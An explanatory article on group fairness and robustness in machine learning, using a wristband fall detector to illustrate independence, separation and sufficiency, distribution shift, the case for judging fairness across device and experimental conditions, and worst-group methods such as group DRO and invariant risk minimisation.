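# Fairness across experimental conditions: robustness and generalisation as alternatives to group fairness in machine learning

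## What do fairness and robustness mean in machine learning?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers usually judge it first by its average accuracy on examples it was not trained on. Fairness and robustness are two further standards, covering what that average can hide. Fairness concerns how a model's decisions and errors affect different people, and robustness is the degree to which its performance holds when conditions change. In *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) write that fairness is motivated by a principle of non-discrimination, and robustness by the wish for models that still work on data unlike their training data.

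Fairness and robustness both apply to a wristband that detects falls. Its accelerometer measures motion, and software (the detector) classifies each few seconds of signal as "fall" or "no fall". When the detector registers a fall, the wristband calls for help. People of twenty and people of eighty wear it, and the same software runs on several device models. The detector can miss a fall or raise a false alarm. Missing a fall is usually worse, because a long time on the floor is associated with more hospital stays and deaths (Brew, Faux and Blanchard, *Effectiveness of a Smartwatch App in Detecting Induced Falls*, 2022).

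### Fairness between individuals and between groups

Individual fairness requires a model to treat any two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) turned this principle into a mathematical condition. Let d(x, x′) measure how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and let D measure how different the model's outputs for them are. Individual fairness then requires

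D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′),

so that outputs differ no more than the people do. All the difficulty sits in d. Suppose an eighty-year-old sinks to the floor beside a chair and a student trips over a kerb. A distance built on peak acceleration puts the two events far apart and lets the wristband treat them differently. A distance built on the need for help puts them close together and does not. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, count this reliance on a known distance as the main drawback of individual notions.

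Group fairness avoids the problem by requiring some statistic of a model's predictions or errors to be equal across groups defined by a sensitive attribute. A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, for which unequal treatment is a recognised concern. To define the three most common versions of group fairness, let A be the wearer's age group, Y the true outcome (1 for a fall, 0 for none) and Ŷ the detector's prediction. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and | means "given".

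- Independence, Ŷ ⊥ A: the detector raises alarms equally often for younger and older wearers.
- Separation, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y: real falls set off the alarm equally often at every age, and so do non-falls.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | Ŷ: an alarm is equally likely to mean a real fall at every age, and silence is equally likely to hide one.

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) lists other names for the same conditions: independence is also called demographic or statistical parity, separation is called equalised odds, and sufficiency is called predictive parity or calibration within groups.

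An invented test shows how to compute them. Its 400 events are either falls or jolts that a detector might mistake for a fall, such as sitting down hard.

| Wearers | Falls | Falls detected | Non-falls | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 50 | 45 | 150 | 6 |
| Older | 100 | 70 | 100 | 8 |

The detector catches 45 of 50 falls by younger people (90%) and 70 of 100 falls by older people (70%), a difference of 20 percentage points. It raises false alarms on 6 of 150 non-falls by younger people (4%) and 8 of 100 non-falls by older people (8%), a difference of 4 points. Equalised odds with a tolerance ε requires both differences to be within ε, so the equalised-odds gap is the larger of the two, 20 points. Equality of opportunity, a weaker criterion, compares only the detection rates, so its gap is also 20 points.

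The other two criteria, independence and sufficiency, give a different picture of the same detector. It raises an alarm for 25.5% of younger people's events and 39% of older people's, so independence fails, but one would hope for a higher rate among older wearers because they fell more. Sufficiency appears nearly satisfied when the detector raises an alarm, since 88% of alarms are correct for the younger group and 90% for the older group. But among events without an alarm, only 3% were falls in the younger group, compared with 25% in the older group.

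An engineer also cannot satisfy all three criteria at once. If she raised the older group to the younger group's standard, with 90% of falls detected and 4% false alarms, separation would hold exactly. Alarms would then follow 47% of older people's events, and 96% of those alarms would be correct. The gap in alarm rates would have grown, and an alarm would no longer be equally likely to be correct in both groups. This happens because the base rates differ, with falls making up half of the older group's events and a quarter of the younger group's. Separation seems the most sensible of the three criteria for fall detection because it compares people to whom the same thing happened, though it depends on accurate records of what happened.

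When a detector outputs a probability instead of a yes or no, separation requires the whole distribution of scores to match between groups among examples with the same true label. Makar and D'Amour define equalised odds, the usual test for separation, as comparing only the average scores, so a model can pass it without satisfying separation. Some researchers don't require equality and instead try to improve performance for whichever group the model performs worst for, an approach known as minimax fairness.

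### Conditions, environments and distribution shift

A condition is a circumstance under which people use or test a system, such as the device, its position on the body, the activity or the building. Unlike age, the device model and the tightness of the strap can change for the same wearer, but differences in performance are calculated in the same way. Brew and colleagues pushed 22 blindfolded volunteers onto crash mats while they wore one or two of three smartwatch models running the same fall-detection app. The app caught 174 of 226 falls (77.0%) and raised 3 alarms in 268 non-falls (1.1%). (The paper gives a false-positive rate of 1.7%, which is 3 out of the 177 alarms.) Detection rates for the three watch models were 78.8%, 71.8% and 82.1%. With device model in the place of A, the difference between the best and the worst is 10.3 points, which was not statistically significant with so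 few falls. The app did detect significantly more of the sideways falls towards the wrist with the watch (92.5%) than of those away from it (76.3%). The oldest volunteer was 52, so the experiment did not test how well the app works for older wearers.

An environment, or domain, represents a condition mathematically as a subset of the data with its own probability distribution P(X, A, Y), where X is the sensor signal. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one it meets in use. Barrainkua and colleagues classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes, though most real shifts combine more than one type. In demographic shift, the mix of groups changes, as when a care home buys wristbands that students tested. Covariate shift changes how common certain signals are but not what a given signal means, as when icy pavements cause more sliding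 steps. Label shift changes how common falls are, while falls in each age group still look as they did before. In concept shift, the relationship between signals and falls changes. If new hardware under-reports hard jolts, for example, a reading that used to mean a stumble may now mean a fall.

Fall detection is a severe case. Recording 100 real falls takes roughly 100,000 days of monitoring, so many researchers train detectors on falls that young, healthy volunteers stage in laboratories. In *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026) trained six detection methods on staged falls and tested them, unchanged, on 150 real falls from a collection in which the average participant was 76. The sensors were worn at the waist or lower back. The team scored each method by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of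 falls detected. Five of the six scored 0.94 to 0.98 on staged falls held out of training, but 0.37 to 0.62 on real ones. One of these five detected 95% of staged falls and 24% of real falls. The sixth method, which relies partly on fixed thresholds of physical acceleration, dropped much less, from 0.74 to 0.67.

Real falls may be harder to detect, but that does not explain the whole drop. The method that scored best on staged falls reached only 0.50 on real falls when it was trained on staged ones, and 0.83 when it was trained on real ones. The comparison cannot show how much of the loss comes from age, because the staged falls came from laboratory volunteers, while the real falls were accidents among mostly elderly patients. There is less evidence for wristbands, and *Online Fall Detection Using Wrist Devices* gives the shortage of wrist recordings as a reason for collecting new data on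 the daily activities of elderly people.

The trial on real falls was an out-of-distribution test, meaning its test data came from a different distribution than the training data. The high scores on staged falls came from an in-distribution test, which uses test data held out from the same pool as the training data.

### Training on the average, testing on the unseen

Ordinary training encourages such failures. It chooses the model f that minimises the average loss over all n training examples,

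(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is a penalty for a wrong prediction. The average loss on a given distribution is the model's risk there. If an environment e supplies a share wₑ of the data and the model's risk in it is Rₑ, training minimises Σ wₑRₑ. Suppose 90% of the recordings come from a popular wristband, with an error rate of 5%, and 10% from a rare one, with 30%. The average is 7.5%. Cutting the popular device's error by one point lowers that average as much as cutting the rare device's error by nine, so the optimiser has little reason to attend to the rare device. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest Rₑ instead.

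Testing can hide the same weakness. Researchers on activity recognition, the task of telling from sensor signals whether someone is walking, sitting or falling, used to divide their recordings into training and test data at random. The same person could then appear in both sets, and a model could score well because it was trained on that person's gait. Leave-one-subject-out testing avoids this by training on everyone but one person, testing on that person, and repeating the process for each participant. Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019), in *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, found that random division inflated scores by about 10%, and by 16% when the stretches of signal overlapped. Models still perform worse on new people. Burzer, King and colleagues (2026), in *HARENA*, ran 16 neural-network designs and three older methods on 29 datasets, holding out people one at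 a time or in small groups. They found a median drop of 15.0 points on people who were not in the training data, about three times the typical spread between designs.

The procedure can also hold out groups other than people. *Too Good To Be True* (2023) describes a general form in which the tester groups the data by any chosen label, such as the collection date, and never lets one group appear in both training and test data. If the label is the device model, this is a leave-one-device-out test. *HeteroWear* (Mohammadpour and Shaeri, 2026) uses recordings from a mix of phones and watches to show that success with new people does not guarantee success with new hardware. The model's F1 score, averaged over activities, was 0.823 on unseen people, and 0.755 and 0.771 when particular devices were held out. The dataset has only nine participants and the results come from single runs, so the size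 of the difference is uncertain. In this paper, "LODO" stands for leave-one-dataset-out, not leave-one-device-out.

### Three questions under one heading

The mathematics of fairness and robustness overlaps a good deal. Barrainkua and colleagues observe that robustness researchers look for data representations that do not vary between domains, while fairness researchers look for ones that do not vary with the sensitive attribute. This similarity makes it easy to confuse three questions that have separate answers. Three imaginary fall detectors illustrate the differences. The figures are the percentages of falls each detector misses.

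| Detector | Younger, device 1 | Younger, device 2 | Older, device 1 | Older, device 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Q | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| R | 10 | 15 | 10 | 45 |

The idea that equal performance across experimental conditions might count as fairness comes from work on wearables, notably *(Un)fair devices*, a review by Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2026). Q would fail this standard because its performance differs between devices, although it serves both age groups equally on each one. P would meet it, since it works identically on both devices, even though it misses three times as many falls among older people.

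Group fairness can be lost when the data shift. With R, the age groups are equal on the first device and 30 points apart on the second. Barrainkua and colleagues give the example of a disease-prediction model that is fair in one hospital and unfair in another that serves a different community. The effect depends on the kind of shift. Pure label shift preserves separation, because each group's falls and non-falls look the same as before, so the detector flags the same share of each. But it can break independence. If half of the younger wearers' events in the invented test had been falls instead of a quarter, their alarm rate would have risen from 25.5% to 47% with no change in the detector. Covariate and concept shift can break either criterion.

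*Are all groups equally protected against disturbances?* A disturbance is a change to the signal that doesn't change the true answer, such as electrical noise or a loose strap. Groups are equally protected if it lowers the detector's performance by the same amount for each. If the second device in the table only adds noise, R loses 5 points for younger wearers and 35 for older wearers. Groups can also differ in how often they encounter disturbances. Yfantidou and colleagues mention that wearables fit poorly on smaller wrists, which are more common among women and children. If a detector initially performs equally well for all groups, a disturbance breaks the fairness guarantee exactly when it affects them unequally, as it does with R. Equal protection doesn't close an existing gap, since a detector that loses ten points in every group keeps the gap it had.

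The subject here is whether robustness across conditions is itself a kind of fairness, and answers to the other two questions are evidence about it. If a change of device mostly harms older wearers, a test across devices can expose a harm to that group even if nobody recorded their ages. But the same test will show no problem with a detector that behaves like P.

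## What is the case for judging fairness by conditions instead of sensitive attributes?

A pedestrian detector should work equally well in any weather, and a face-verification system should work equally well for any ethnicity. In *Adaptation and Generalization for Unknown Sensitive Factors of Variations*, Paul and Burlina (2021) treated both as cases of one requirement, that a model's performance should not vary with known factors in the data, and called this a natural extension of fairness. They measured this variation the same way for every factor, by sorting the test images into subpopulations and subtracting the lowest accuracy from the highest. In their experiments, the subpopulations differed in skin colour, brightness or road-sign size.

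Yfantidou and colleagues reached a similar idea by reviewing what researchers already do. They first posted *(Un)fair devices*, their review of research on phones and wearables, in 2023 and have since extended it to papers published up to 2025. They found few comparisons between groups of people, but thought this low count understated the field's work on fairness. They write that researchers do try to build fairer models, "perhaps not across sensitive attributes but differing experimental conditions".

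### What wearables researchers already test

The evidence comes from one journal, the *Proceedings of the ACM on Interactive, Mobile, Wearable and Ubiquitous Technologies* (IMWUT), between 2018 and 2025. Yfantidou and colleagues used search terms broad enough to retrieve about 58% of everything it published. They screened 957 papers and kept 89, about 5% of the journal's output. To qualify, a paper had to measure how performance differed by a sensitive attribute, from a long list that included age, gender, race, disease, weight, height, language and employment. Even among the 89, three papers in four reported no attempt to reduce unfairness. To see whether the journal was unusual, the researchers repeated the exercise on five other journals and conferences for 2022, where 12 of 514 papers qualified.

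Yfantidou and colleagues then searched the same 89 papers for other ways of checking that a system works widely. They describe three such practices, which they found in 67% of the papers, or about 60.

An ablation study in machine learning usually means removing part of a model to see what it contributed, but Yfantidou and colleagues also apply the term to changes in the user's behaviour, the device, the surroundings or the experimental set-up. A researcher might test whether a breathing monitor still works when the wearer moves, the sampling rate drops, the room is noisy or the sensor sits further away. Some tests are specific to the task, such as trying a sleep-posture system on beds of different sizes and mattresses of different firmness. The category is loose, though, because it also includes changes to the amount of training data and the network's architecture, which are engineers' choices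 rather than conditions that users encounter.

Researchers can also test a system outside the laboratory. This can reveal a lot, as it did with the fall detectors that performed much worse on real falls than on staged ones. About 54% of the 89 papers reported laboratory studies, 29% reported studies in everyday use, and 8.5% reported both. Three in ten of the laboratory studies (roughly 14 of 48) found no bias, compared with one in twenty of the field studies (roughly 1 of 26). Yfantidou and colleagues conclude that controlled settings can conceal bias. That is plausible, but the numbers are small and the comparison is between different systems doing different tasks. Field studies might also find more bias because they recruit more people, or more varied ones. The seven or eight papers that reported both settings would be better evidence, because the same system can be tested in both.

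The remaining practice is personalisation, used in one paper in five, which means training separate models for individuals or for groups with a shared trait. One team explored separate models by body-mass index for a necklace that detects eating, partly because the distance between the neck and the proximity sensor varies with body size. Other teams split their models by age, gender or skin tone. These are sensitive attributes, so this kind of personalisation depends on the labels that conditions are supposed to replace.

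### Why groups are hard to compare in sensor data

Conditions are also more practical to use than groups, because developers usually know the device model and sampling rate but often don't know their users' sensitive attributes. Of the papers that Yfantidou and colleagues analysed, fewer than four in ten reported participants' ages, fewer than two in ten their education, and only one in ten their race. *Ethical Fairness without Demographics in Human-Centered AI* (2026) adds that such attributes may be private, regulated or undesirable to collect.

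When researchers do record an attribute, they often have too few people in some groups to learn much. The papers that reported race had 625 participants on average, of whom 556 were White, leaving 69 for everyone else. If a detector failed for 10% of people in both groups, the measured gap between samples of these sizes could still reach about 7.5 percentage points by chance (the 95% margin). Conditions are easier to study because the same person can try several. Twenty volunteers who each try two watches give twenty comparisons in which age, skin and gait stay the same.

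Sensor signals also make it hard to notice that a group is missing or badly served. Skin tone is visible in a photograph but not in a series of blood-oxygen readings. A change in heart rate is similarly ambiguous, since it may come from stress or alcohol. However, Yfantidou and colleagues point out that models can predict demographic characteristics from signals as plain as heart rate and steps. A model might therefore treat groups differently based on something no engineer can see in the data, and the only way to find out is to compare the groups.

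The difficulty of measuring fairness in sensing systems gives no reason to prefer conditions to groups, because it affects both. Equalised odds suits yes-or-no detection, but many sensing systems estimate a number, such as heart rate, or distinguish among a dozen activities. Yfantidou and colleagues note that fairness definitions for numerical predictions are rare, that two common software libraries, AIF360 and FairLearn, lack metrics designed for them, and that nobody has a clear threshold for acceptable performance. Someone who compares heart-rate errors on two watches still has to choose an error measure and decide how large a gap is too large.

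### When the device stands in for its owner

Yfantidou and colleagues use the term "indirect notions of fairness" for harms people suffer because of their equipment. Their main example is federated learning, in which many devices train one model together while keeping their own data. A cheap phone may lack the power to train a large model, so the system leaves it out and its owner's data contribute nothing. A slow internet connection can have the same effect. Neither device power nor connection quality is a sensitive attribute, but connection quality is associated with income, race, nationality, gender and age.

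Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues (2024), in *Illuminating the Unseen*, distinguish identity-based harm, which depends on who the user is, from situation-based harm, which depends on the device, the infrastructure or the surroundings. They imagine an algorithm that infers behaviour from phone data and was trained mostly on iPhones. It may work badly on Android phones and, because these cost less than half as much on average, fail poorer people more often.

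*Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* (2026) describes a model that predicts health from medical records and wearables, and its performance differed slightly by device type. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random person who has the outcome above one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.732 for people with only a wrist accelerometer, 0.749 for those whose smartwatch had an optical pulse sensor, and 0.761 for those with a mix of devices. The paper also warns that wearable ownership correlates with socioeconomic factors. Because different people owned the different devices, the gap may come from the people instead of the sensors.

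*Beyond the Pocket* (2025), an international study of users' preferences, found that where people carry a device depends partly on their gender and age, as well as on fashion and comfort. Many benchmark datasets fix the position in advance, for example in a front trouser pocket. A model that works only in that position is likely to work unequally well for men and women. Testing it in several positions could expose the problem without recording anyone's gender.

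These examples make a good case for testing across devices and placements, but a weaker one for replacing group comparisons with those tests. The Android example is troubling because poorer people are more likely to own the phones, and someone has to compare ownership between richer and poorer people to know that. Whether a gap between phones would be unfair if rich and poor people owned them equally is a separate question.

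### Gaps that demographic comparisons miss

The case for conditions would be stronger if a system passed a comparison by sensitive attributes and still served people badly. Zhang and colleagues offer one possible example, a model that predicts how engaged school pupils say they are in class, on a scale from 1 to 5. It uses data from wristbands and weather stations, and the dataset covers 23 pupils and 291 questionnaires.

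The team found no significant difference by gender, but did find one by temperature. For emotional engagement, the mean squared error was 0.631 when pupils were comfortable, 0.822 when they wanted the room cooler and 0.742 when they wanted it warmer. Of the 23 pupils, 22 were comfortable at some point and 20 wanted the room cooler at another. Most pupils therefore contributed data under both conditions, so no comparison between fixed groups of pupils could have found the difference.

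The statistical evidence is weak. The significance test compared average signed errors, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out, rather than squared errors. Squared error also differs between the sexes, at 0.711 for girls and 0.822 for boys on cognitive engagement, and 0.800 for girls and 0.674 for boys on behavioural engagement. With so few pupils, it is hard to tell whether any of these differences would recur. Zhang and colleagues made 45 comparisons with a reference group, across five factors and three kinds of engagement. Six were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about two.

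As a remedy, they also gave the model information about each pupil's language class. This narrowed the gap between language classes but left the gap between comfortable and uncomfortable pupils about as large as before. A developer who narrows the gap for one condition therefore can't assume that the gaps for other conditions will narrow too.

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) cites an evaluation of a breast-cancer screening system that the US regulator had cleared. The system performed fairly across race, ethnicity and age, but worse for certain subgroups defined by features of the image or the disease, so an audit limited to demographics could have passed it. The paper also cites work on breast-cancer prediction in which correcting poor results for women with dense breasts reduced disparities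 for Black patients.

Few researchers look for such gaps. Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI and found that 90% compared demographic groups, while only four (5%) compared scanners or hospitals. Some of that imbalance arises because they included only studies that assessed group fairness. They also spoke to 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools under consideration at Stanford's hospitals, and identified eleven groups at risk. One was patients on dialysis, whose laboratory results fluctuate more than the tool may account for. Another was patients with limited English, who may misunderstand their discharge instructions. None of the 73 studies had compared patients by their English proficiency. Neither dialysis nor limited English is on the usual list of sensitive attributes, but both define groups of people, so one could protect these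 patients by extending the list, without adopting a new notion of fairness.

### The other 868 papers

All 89 papers behind the 67% figure had compared performance by some sensitive attribute, because Yfantidou and colleagues excluded papers that had not. The figure therefore describes researchers who tested both groups and conditions, and does not show that wearables researchers in general test conditions in place of groups. Any papers that tested only conditions would be among the 868 excluded. A much smaller review by Zhang and colleagues, of nine papers on algorithms that detect depression from phones and wearables, is not encouraging about how often researchers consider conditions. Most of the studies had taken account of the time of data collection, but fewer had considered the type of device.

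Researchers may also test many conditions without considering fairness. *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction* (2026) describes a model trained on recordings from wrist-worn accelerometers. Its developers also tested it on waist-worn accelerometers and two brands of pedometer. On the waist data it reached an average AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.664 for the best competing model. They took the results as a sign that it had learned general rhythms of movement rather than the quirks of one sensor. This is a claim about reliability, since the AUROC figures compare different models on the same device. A fairness test would check whether one model performs equally well on two devices.

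The motive matters more when reliability and fairness call for different tests, as they often do. A developer interested in reliability can stop once average performance is good enough on each new dataset, but one interested in fairness has to report the gap in performance and ask who gets the worse results.

Another weakness is that the number of possible conditions is unlimited, while the law supplies a list of protected attributes. Yfantidou and colleagues say that the choice of conditions depends heavily on the domain. In practice the developer makes that choice, and she could test a device on ten mattresses but never with a loose strap.

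Paul and Burlina tried to avoid this problem by having software find the important factors. They trained an image generator on photographs of road signs so that it produced ten adjustable factors, then added synthetic images covering the full range of one factor to the classifier's training data. For a factor that resembled lighting, this reduced the accuracy gap on synthetic images from 18.5 points to 2.8. But on real photographs sorted by measured brightness, the gap rose from 2.1 points to 3.3. For sign size, the gap on real photographs fell from 3.3 points to 2.8. They caution against calling a classifier fair on the basis of discovered factors alone.

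### Fourteen recommendations

Yfantidou and colleagues describe group fairness as the focus of their review, and they end it with fourteen recommendations that include both group comparisons and tests across experimental conditions.

| Stage | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | 1. Identify likely biases at the design stage, including those related to body type. 2. Recruit enough people, and varied ones. 3. Use varied annotators. 4. Report protected attributes. |
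| Exploring and preparing data | 5. Check data for anomalies by group, and adjust for device placement and activity. 6. Trace measurement errors to the hardware. 7. Check how processing choices affect different groups. |
| Building and evaluating the model | 8. Try existing methods for reducing bias. 9. Consider indirect notions of fairness, such as device diversity and connectivity. 10. Use several fairness metrics, including for overlapping groups. 11. Generate synthetic data for under-represented groups. |
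| Using the model | 12. Monitor performance as data and users change. 13. Reassess the model on data collected after release. 14. Be open about changes between versions. |

Recommendations 4, 10 and 11 require some knowledge of users' sensitive attributes, while 6 and 9 mostly concern equipment. Recommendation 5 involves both, because a sensor that slips more on some groups' bodies can produce anomalies that look like traits of those groups.

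*Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* (Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with the same lead author, shows why she would want to keep comparing groups. It found that biases in personal health data most affected women and people with health problems such as diabetes, joint trouble and high blood pressure. Models trained on the data reproduced or amplified these biases. A test that only swapped devices could have missed them.

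FairComp, a workshop on fairness and robustness in ubiquitous computing, also brings the two concerns together. The field covers phones, wearables and sensors in everyday surroundings. Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2023) proposed the workshop in *FairComp* for the field's conference that year. They invited new definitions of fairness and robustness, work on unfair allocation of energy and connectivity, and sensor datasets that include protected attributes. FairComp's *Tentative Program* lists a keynote on fairness and robustness by Flora Salim, who later co-wrote *Illuminating the Unseen*. The announcement for FairComp (2024) still described both fairness and robustness as unexplored in the field, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its researchers had been practising one as a form of the other all along.

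## How can robustness be written as a fairness criterion?

The definitions of independence, separation and sufficiency work for any label that sorts the data into subsets, so an engineer can replace the sensitive attribute A with an environment E, such as the device model. Conversely, *FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) defines environments by attributes such as gender and race, so that fairness between groups becomes comparable performance across environments.

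For a fall detector that runs on several devices, the three criteria become:

- Independence, Ŷ ⊥ E: the detector raises alarms equally often on every device.
- Separation, Ŷ ⊥ E | Y: real falls set off the alarm equally often on every device, and so do non-falls.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ E | Ŷ: an alarm is equally likely to mean a real fall whichever device sent it, and silence is equally likely to hide one.

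Independence is the hardest criterion to defend because it requires alarm rates to be equal across devices. Care homes may buy one model and running clubs another, and people in care homes fall more. Separation fits most complaints about hardware. Brew and colleagues carried out half of a separation test when they compared detection rates on three watch models; a full test would also compare false alarm rates. Sufficiency matters to the staff who answer the calls. If they cannot see which device sent an alarm, it needs to be equally likely to indicate a real fall on every device.

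A simpler comparison uses only the risk Rₑ in each environment, and it also works for predictions such as heart rate. It counts a missed fall the same as a false alarm unless the loss weights them differently.

### Four summaries of the risks

With more than a few environments the risks will never be exactly equal, so a tester needs a single number to describe how unequal or how bad they are. Four are in use or easy to define:

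- the largest gap, max Rₑ − min Rₑ;
- the variance of the Rₑ around their mean;
- the worst case, max Rₑ;
- a low quantile of performance, for example the accuracy that the model reaches or exceeds in 90% of environments.

They can rank the same detectors in different orders. Here are three invented ones, each tested on ten devices.

| Detector | Error rates | Largest gap | Variance (squared points) | Worst error | Accuracy reached on 9 of 10 devices |
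|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10% on nine devices, 30% on one | 20 points | 36 | 30% | 90% |
| T | 16% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 16% | 84% |
| U | 30% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 30% | 70% |

By gap or variance, U is as good as T and better than S, even though S makes fewer errors than U on nine devices and no more on the tenth. Philosophers call this levelling down. By worst case, T is best, and S and U tie. By the quantile, S is best, because the quantile leaves out the one device on which S fails. Few people would accept that omission if the ten subsets were ethnic groups, and it is hardly more acceptable if the tenth device is the cheap one.

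Researchers in robustness and fairness arrived at some of these summaries separately. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) lists pairs of corresponding methods from the two fields. V-REx, a robustness method, penalises the variance of the risks across environments. The corresponding fairness method evens out risk across demographic groups using conditional value at risk, the average over the worst-off share. For S, the average over the worst two devices is 20%, which reflects the failing device without depending on it alone.

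### The worst environment and the worst mixture

The worst case has a property that the other three lack. Suppose a share qₑ of future use takes place in environment e, where the shares are not negative and add up to one. The overall risk is then Σ qₑRₑ. Over all possible mixtures q,

max Σ qₑRₑ = max Rₑ,

where the maximum on the left runs over mixtures and the one on the right over single environments. The proof is short. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the left side is at most the right. Putting all the weight on the worst environment reaches that value, so the two are equal. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use this identity to turn a problem about infinitely many distributions into one about a short list of groups.

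Of the two wristbands, the common one has an error rate of 5% and the rare one 30%. If the rare one accounts for a share q of use, the overall error is 5 + 25q per cent. That gives 7.5% at today's share of one tenth, and 30% in a care home that buys only the rare one. An engineer who wants to limit the overall error for any mix of the two devices has to lower the 30%. She would do the same if her aim were to treat the devices' owners fairly by helping the worse-off group. Worst-group fairness is therefore robustness to a change in the mix of groups, whether the groups are devices, hospitals or ages.

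The identity applies to averages over events, such as error rates. It fails for AUROC, which compares pairs of events that may come from different devices. Suppose a detector scores non-falls 0.1 and falls 0.2 on one device, and non-falls 0.8 and falls 0.9 on a second. Its AUROC is 1 on each device but 0.75 on an equal mixture of the two, because non-falls on the second device score higher than falls on the first.

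A more serious limit is that the mixtures contain only known environments, each with its distribution unchanged. A third wristband with an error rate of 45% is not a blend of the first two, so a guarantee of 30% does not cover it. The guarantee also does not hold if the distribution within one environment changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within a minority group of photographs, and most existing methods lost a good deal of accuracy on their worst group.

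Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, widen the guarantee by replacing each Rₑ with the highest risk on any distribution within a distance εₑ of that group's data. This could cover a new sensor whose signals closely resemble a known one's. Someone has to choose εₑ, but *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) points out that the right amount of protection is generally unknown and may differ between groups. It proposes learning the amount from validation data, which are examples set aside for choosing settings.

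### Training for the worst group

Group DRO puts the worst case into training. The version by Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to one.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

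Groups with high losses gain weight, and the model improves on them until another group becomes the worst.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on a condition and a sensitive attribute. In Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the condition is the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the sensitive attribute is gender. Blond men are rare in the set. The table gives each method's test accuracy in per cent after tuning.

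| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0 | 63.7 | 94.9 | 47.8 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 83.3 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Equal sampling, a much simpler remedy, achieves most of the gain here, but it did not help on a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. There, the worst group's accuracy was 64.8% with equal sampling, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group DRO.

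The gains depend on stopping the network from memorising its training data. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst CelebA group. Both networks had fitted almost every training example, so there was no group with a high training loss for group DRO to weight more heavily. Group DRO made a difference only after Sagawa and colleagues added a much stronger penalty on large parameters or stopped training early.

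Each group in these experiments combined an attribute with a true label, such as "male" with "blond". This links the method to separation. For a fall detector, the error rate among older people's real falls is one minus their detection rate. If every group's error rate is at most r, detection rates can differ by at most r, and so can false-alarm rates. Reducing the worst group's error rate therefore lowers the maximum possible equalised-odds gap, even though the training does not aim for equality.

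### Invariant risk minimisation and sufficiency

Group DRO can only work on environments in its training data, whereas invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to work in environments nobody has recorded. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies with the place while the link between cows and their shape stays the same, so a model should not rely on the grass.

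IRM divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns features into a prediction. It minimises the total risk Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ) on one condition: the same w must be the best possible classifier on those features in every training environment. That problem is too hard to solve directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, minimises

Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

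Here w is a single number that multiplies the model's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the slope is not zero, scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in that environment, so the shared classifier is not the best one there and the penalty grows.

The condition is a form of sufficiency. For the usual losses, the best prediction from a set of features is the average outcome among examples that have them. If one classifier is best everywhere, that average must be the same everywhere:

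E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e′] for any two environments e and e′.

When Y is fall or no fall, this means the probability of a fall given the features is the same on every device. If age groups replace the devices, the condition becomes sufficiency between groups, with Φ in place of Ŷ. Creager and colleagues make this connection explicit.

A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how the condition differs from the worst-case criterion. X₁ causes Y, which equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ². Y in turn causes X₂, which equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best regression gives X₂ a coefficient of 10/11 in the first and 20/21 in the second, because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y. A regression fitted to any mixture of the two also gives a large coefficient to X₂, so group DRO does too, and its predictions fail in a new environment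 where X₂ is no longer related to Y. Only the rule that predicts Y to be X₁ has the same coefficient in every environment.

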